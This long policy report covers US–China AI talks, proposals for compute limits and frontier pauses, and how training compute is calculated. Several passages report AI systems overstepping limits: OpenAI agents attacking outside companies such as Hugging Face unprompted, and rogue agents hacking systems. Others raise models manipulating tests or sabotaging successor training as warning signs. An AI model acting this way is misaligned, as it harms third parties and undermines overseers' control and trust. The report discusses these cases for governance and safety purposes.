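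The governments also have not published any rule on what should follow an alert. They could add terms like those in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country undertook to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The AI channel does not yet have a definition of the incidents it covers, a duty to warn or a duty for the responsible government to act. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give.

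A government might also have good reasons to keep quiet. If American officials warned Beijing that a company had lost control of an unreleased model, they would reveal that the model existed, something about its abilities, and a security failure. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with "no enforceable commitments". Both governments would find this easier to accept, but either could stay silent when a warning was embarrassing. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that staff on both sides regularly exchange information outside emergencies, so that they know each other and a first message does not itself cause alarm.

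Neither September text sets a date for the channel to open, and Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen do not mention it.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

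Bessent described the understanding in several ways in the interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. These would be quite different commitments. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A navy that let AI control such a gun would break a rule about "any" military decision, but would probably comply with a rule about launching major operations.

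The word "involved" is also vague. It covers an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by AI, and arguably one who switched the system on hours earlier. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons required human *control*. The Shenzhen understanding would apply a weaker requirement to far more military activity.

The Chinese accounts do not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention weapons or military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese report includes the same sentence and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention military AI either.

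China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong. China's main readout from Lima in 2024 also left out a point on military AI that a second document then confirmed. Xi may well have agreed in conversation to something like what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into a more specific promise. The public evidence for the understanding is Bessent's own account, which he gave while presenting the results of a trip that had produced no announced trade deal. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

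Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models and defended the chip restrictions that the Commerce Department had tightened three days before the summit.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November, but it is still unclear whether AI officials met separately that month. ABC News reported in September that an "AI-specific dialogue" was scheduled for November, which sounds like a meeting of delegations, but Yonhap said the promise appeared to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's reports on that meeting do not mention a separate AI session.

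If Yonhap was right, the presidents discussed AI, as their governments had promised. But the meeting also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs, migration and online fraud, which would have left little time to define an AI incident. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams had to keep up with communication between the leaders. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark also fits the AI dialogue.

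### Is any of it binding?

The record of a meeting can be a binding agreement. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were one, because the ministers had listed commitments in them as well as recording a discussion. So each of the 2026 results is worth checking for binding commitments, even though nobody has called any of them a treaty.

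The September passages on AI come closest to being binding, but it is much more natural to read them as political commitments. Both governments used the verb "agree" and nearly the same wording, but they published the passages in separate written summaries, and neither has published a signed common text. The passages also contain very little that a government could violate. A promise to exchange views is kept as soon as the two sides talk, and the promise to establish a channel has no deadline.

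The table separates political commitments, which both governments have made publicly, from results that only one government has announced.

| Result | Who has described it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (May) | Both governments | Political commitment, kept in September |
| Regular AI dialogue (September) | Both, in writing | Political commitment |
| Incident channel (September) | Both, in writing | Political commitment to set one up |
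| Use of the name "super intelligence" (September) | White House | Only announced |
| Crisis communication between the militaries (September) | Both, in writing | Political commitment to further work, with a memorandum to follow |
| Human involvement in major military action (November) | Bessent | Only announced |
| Action plan for the overall relationship (November) | Xinhua | Only announced |

The incident channel would be the easiest of these to make binding. The 1963 hotline was set up through a short memorandum of understanding that both governments treated as an international agreement, and an American president could conclude a similar one on AI as an executive agreement. The military understanding would be harder to make binding, because the two governments would first have to agree on one of Bessent's versions of it and then decide what counts as a major action.

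Political commitments can still have practical effects. The presidents promised talks in May, and the governments held them four months later, whereas the second round planned under Biden never took place. But either government could abandon the dialogue or the channel at any time without breaking international law.

### How much should the dialogue try to cover?

Many specialists want the dialogue to stay narrow. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren examined earlier US–China mechanisms and used the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea as one model. They found that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. They recommend a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents so that the two sides have working lines of communication before a crisis.

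The 2026 dialogue only partly meets these conditions. Both governments seem to see value in it, since both fear misuse by terrorists and criminals. But they have published no schedule beyond November, and their subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include export controls, which China would describe as withholding a benefit, and intellectual property, which the United States would call a risk.

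A narrow approach has support in China as well. One Tsinghua scholar has called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges on how to test AI systems, exercises in which each side works through an imagined accident, and discussions of terminology. Officials could begin this work without giving up anything important. Two testing centers could compare how they check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, without showing each other their most advanced models.

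China's government has a larger aim than the warnings about incidents that Bessent proposed in New York. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, when a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo, the ministry spokesman, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments could both be satisfied for a while, with the Americans treating the dialogue as a warning system and the Chinese treating it as a step toward global rules. But they also had different purposes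 at the Geneva talks, which went badly.

Guo also called the dialogue integral to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This gives Chinese officials a reason to continue the talks while relations are good and to stop them if relations worsen. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, described the wider political relationship as one of the main obstacles even to unofficial talks.

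The main worry about a narrow approach is that the governments will build a channel and do nothing more. Somebody has to agree on definitions, test the line, run exercises and review what went wrong after the first real alert, and this work can't be done at a summit every few months. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to pair senior officials with technical experts applies here because Bessent and He have the authority to approve a procedure but would need specialists to write one.

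A narrow dialogue would also leave out a compute limit, at least at first. The voluntary channel described in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would carry information about accidents after they happened, and companies could still train whatever models they liked. After a few years of exchanging such information, officials might find it easier to negotiate a limit, because they would share a vocabulary and know whom to call. But they would need new instructions from both presidents before they could put a limit on the agenda.

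## What do proposals for compute limits and frontier pauses ask for?

While the two governments kept limits off their agenda, campaigners, researchers and company staff wrote proposals. Most would not cap training compute, and among the best known, only a draft treaty by researchers in California sets a ceiling in FLOP. Others would make developers stop or slow down when their models reach some level of ability. The heads of the largest American AI companies have endorsed a slower pace, but their firmest promise so far is to let outside evaluators observe their work.

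### The first calls for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. FLI asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

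FLI did not say how to measure "more powerful". OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have calculated the limit. FLI also wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not describe how to verify it. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some listed signatories denied having signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk, who had signed, launched xAI that July.

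Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks this objection no longer applies, since researchers can now observe the dangerous behavior they want to prevent.

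*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, proposed a more precise trigger for a pause later in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They could all resume once they had adequate safeguards. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey did not establish what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and a developer that reported a failed test would be admitting a problem to its competitors.

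On 22 October 2025, FLI released a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 public figures had signed by its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The number of signatories later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

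Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement proposes a ban that would have no fixed end date and would apply to everyone. The ban would also leave most AI development unrestricted, at least at first. But a developer may not know in advance whether its next training run will produce superintelligence, and the statement includes no test or compute figure for deciding when to stop. No government has adopted the ban.

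### A draft treaty with a number in it

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each member would bind the companies on its territory.

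The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model. Without this second limit, a company could keep improving a model it already had. Developers could still do training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but under monitoring.

These limits are very low. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the permitted training compute, GPT-4 about 21 times and Grok 4 about 500 times. So the treaty would immediately stop frontier training in both countries. People could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

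The limits on chips are just as strict. States would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost around half a million dollars in 2025. The threshold is this low so that nobody could use a hidden cluster just below it to break the main ban in any useful time. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, though many such clusters working together could do it much faster.

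The draft also restricts research, so that better training methods do not weaken the limit. Inspectors would check where chips are and how they are used, and states would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The halt would last until AI development could continue without the risks the researchers fear, including human extinction. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly taken up the draft.

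### Limits on what companies do with their compute

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026, in which countries agree to pace the frontier before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. A few weeks later, several of its researchers suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that the United States could instead start at home and extend the rules abroad later. They define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a country, and they offer four ways to do it.

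The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference). The pause would end once the government had rules that allowed training to resume safely.

The second option is a permanent version of the same idea. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with wide access to the company would check these shares. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety portion, so if it used that portion to make its models more capable, its competitors would benefit too. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a given experiment was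 really about safety, which is often debatable.

Unlike the MIRI treaty, this rule restricts compute without setting a ceiling in FLOP. A company that doubled its stock of chips could double the compute it spent on new models while keeping the same 5% share. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the shares as needed.

Their third option would restrict which models a company may use to automate AI research. Their best guess at a rule would allow only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one, and give people longer to discover whether a model was inclined to sabotage its successor's training.

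The researchers' fourth option, and the one they would prefer if governments could run it well, is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government might require each company to keep that risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. The researchers acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

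All four options would at first bind only American companies, which raises the question of whether China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and worse methods to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers rely heavily on American work. But under the nine-month rule, a Chinese laboratory using its newest model for research could have a slightly better assistant than an American laboratory, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

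The researchers describe these ideas as tentative and say they spent less than a week on them. They also claim that the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, though it has not done so.

### The letter from AI company staff

The immediate reason for their work was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Amodei, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter says that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

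In their letter, the AI workers asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter therefore sets no trigger or duration for a slowdown and no rule about who would decide.

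This probably made it easier for so many senior people to sign, since their personal comments express different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing could work only internationally and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

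OpenAI cautiously endorsed the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic had gone further in June by becoming the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

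### What did the companies promise in September 2026?

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some of their own work. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had paused some training after AI agents hacked outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

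Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

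His plan has three steps, with different conditions attached:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This depends on the other companies, and some forms of it need government support because they are legally difficult.
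- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's unconditional promise was about access. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A day later, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest laboratories as having endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, although Musk's statement contained no commitment that anyone could check.

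Over the following days, Altman acknowledged that giving more attention to safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Like Amodei, he said pacing did not mean stopping, and he warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

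Critics suspected that the companies had commercial motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Established companies can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than small ones, but a company interested only in its market position had little reason to invite outsiders to inspect its training and report its failures.

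### What has followed?

The evaluators have started work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organizations that let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

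Efforts to limit the speed of AI development have achieved less. On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a plan for shared measurements, incident reporting and compatible national and international standards. The document also lists three company goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher, the development that OpenAI's employees had wanted to be able to pace. OpenAI intends to use that system to work on alignment and to keep people involved as AI improves itself. A safer method of automating research may well be possible, but a company with this goal was far from a frontier pause.

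Eight days later, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. That could make the audits compulsory, but an audit requirement would not limit how much a company may train.

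Both companies made larger proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and a pacing requirement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

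This seems to conflict with Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause. The two positions are compatible if the company wants the world to be able to pause but thinks that doing so now would be a mistake. Anyone negotiating a limit would still need to know what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

Dario Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI policy closely, quotes his passage on this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but is more critical of Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Anthropic says that by leading the field it can pull competitors toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that the company also pulls them into a faster race, and that even its own standards are badly inadequate.

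OpenAI's proposal of the same day comes closer to a conditional pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company itself argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough at each of a series of capability thresholds before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

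The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It has not said what the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass. According to the same summary, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants competitors to adopt the same rules so that a company that holds back does not fall behind.

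### What did Amodei and Altman ask of the Security Council?

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed that countries begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Next they would build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system, according to Roytburg. The order is sensible because governments could practice verification on a narrow ban before they tried to limit their most valuable industry. But checking for secret weapons work is a different task from measuring a training run, so success with the first would not show that governments could do the second.

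Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. He told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Neither account of the session mentions a request for a ceiling on training compute.

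Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the council a reason to be wary of rules that favor a few large developers. His staff tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's runaway agents, but the models' safeguards blocked this use, so the staff fought off the attack with an open Chinese model. Delangue thinks the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is more dangerous than powerful AI itself.

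Two international appeals followed in November. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no compute limit and, The Next Web reported, no common risk limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year but, in Al Jazeera's account, did not propose a compute limit.

### Proposals written for the US–China talks

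Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, designed a pact for two governments that distrust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) advises them to agree beforehand on warning signs and on what developers must do when the signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance.

Her warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers in both countries would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before they reached it. Compute would have no fixed ceiling and would be one piece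 of evidence among several.

A pact of this kind initially requires less of both governments than the MIRI treaty does, since nobody has to stop anything right away. It could be harder to apply later, because several of the warning signs are visible only from inside a company, and the two governments might disagree about whether the same evidence is reason to stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides gain more by complying.

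Washington think tanks proposed a more modest agenda. On 10 September 2026, ten days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, the Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz. It calls for the two sides to find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they could agree on. IFP, another think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

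Officials could do all of this without deciding whether they want a limit. The published results of the September talks include an exchange of views on risks, which leaves room to discuss urgent concerns, but they do not mention pacing or verification.

The table groups the main proposals by what would make a developer stop or slow down.

| Kind | Proposal | Limit or trigger | Who would have to comply | What would end it | Result by early December 2026 |
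|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute limit | MIRI draft treaty (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training | States that join and their companies | Safe conditions for further development | No government has taken it up |
| Limit on shares of compute | Lifland and colleagues, second option (2026) | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for open safety research | US companies at first | No end date, but regulators adjust the shares | Proposal only |
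| Capability trigger | FLI letter (2023) | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | No leading laboratory announced a pause |
| Capability trigger | FLI statement (2025) | Superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | No ban |
| Capability trigger | Wagman's pact (2026) | Agreed warning signs | Developers in both countries | Safeguards catch up | Absent from the published results of the talks |
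| Capability trigger | OpenAI's thresholds (November 2026) | A series of capability levels | Developers that adopt the standard | Proof of adequate safeguards at each level | First threshold still undefined |
| Voluntary pacing | Amodei's plan (September 2026) | No fixed trigger | Anthropic on access, others by agreement | No end date | Evaluators at work in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Preparation for pacing | Staff letter (July 2026) | None | Nobody yet | Not applicable | No joint US–China effort announced |

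## Would a limit on training compute limit dangerous capabilities?

A ceiling in FLOP, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, reduces danger only if models trained below it cannot do the harm that governments fear. Researchers disagreed about how well compute predicts danger before MIRI drafted its treaty. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended training compute as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, since capability tends to rise with compute and a developer can calculate compute before training. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker was much more doubtful the same year. She called fixed thresholds shortsighted and wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

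Both papers are about thresholds that trigger further duties. Getting the number right matters much more for a ban. If a harmless model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer has some extra paperwork, but a ban would prevent the model from being trained. A ban would also leave dangerous models legal if they were trained below the limit.

### Counting a training run

For most language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

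C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Tracing the error back through the network takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

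Some models use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. With 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would put the model well over the European threshold. A treaty would have to specify which parameters to count.

Inspectors could also estimate training compute from the hardware. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁴ takes about 290. Real runs can be less efficient. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for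 a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that the main training runs of two Chinese companies achieved 15% to 35% of the maximum. At 20%, a run would need twice as many chips to finish in 100 days.

The table applies the 40% rate to Epoch AI's estimates for several models and to three proposed or existing legal figures.

| Training run or legal figure | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
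| MIRI draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 133,000 |
| Grok 4 (speculative) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Some later runs were probably larger, but companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to be sure. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that Anthropic ran the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months using 8-bit numbers. Because these chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a limit in FLOP would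 also need a rule about number formats.

Computing capacity has grown so much that reaching these figures no longer takes long. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data center, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. At the same 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under two days and 10²⁴ in about half an hour.

### Laws that already use a compute figure

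The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the most developed of the existing rules. The EU's requirements for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*, updated this October). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended other parts of the act in July, but in September *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as in force.

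California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Biden's defunct reporting rule used the same threshold, and neither measure caps training compute.

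### How quickly would a fixed limit weaken?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better network designs, training techniques and data, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer at a fixed limit L can reach a capability that would have required L × gᵗ at the start. To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to L / gᵗ.

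If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after two years would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To hold capabilities constant, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ over that time. Threefold was a standard estimate in 2024, but the rate is probably higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it was around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to MIRI's 10²⁴ within two years.

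The next table applies this to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its last two columns show how long developers would take to reach a capability that requires 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. Training compute stays at 10²⁶ FLOP under the limit, while without it compute starts at that level and grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What 10²⁶ FLOP is worth after two years | Limit that would hold capability still after two years | Time to the capability under a fixed limit | Time without a limit |
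|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

The fixed limit would delay this capability by about ten months under Ho's best guess, or by two and a half years at the older threefold rate. The difference matters because, according to Amodei, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

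Nobody has measured the rate well. A common method is to track how the least compute used to reach a given capability level falls over time, but few models have both a known compute figure and comparable test scores. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached the figure in its title by weighting the results for different capability levels by judgment. The median of the same results was 16× per year. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made the estimated growth up to nine times too fast. Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

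The rate might also fall once a limit was in place. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress therefore came from using more compute with designs that work better at large scale, and a limit would stop developers from scaling up in this way. By this account the yearly gain at 10²³ FLOP is only 2.2-fold, but that figure is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Better data can also improve a model without more compute, and Ho notes that capabilities rose over the previous year although training compute had not grown much.

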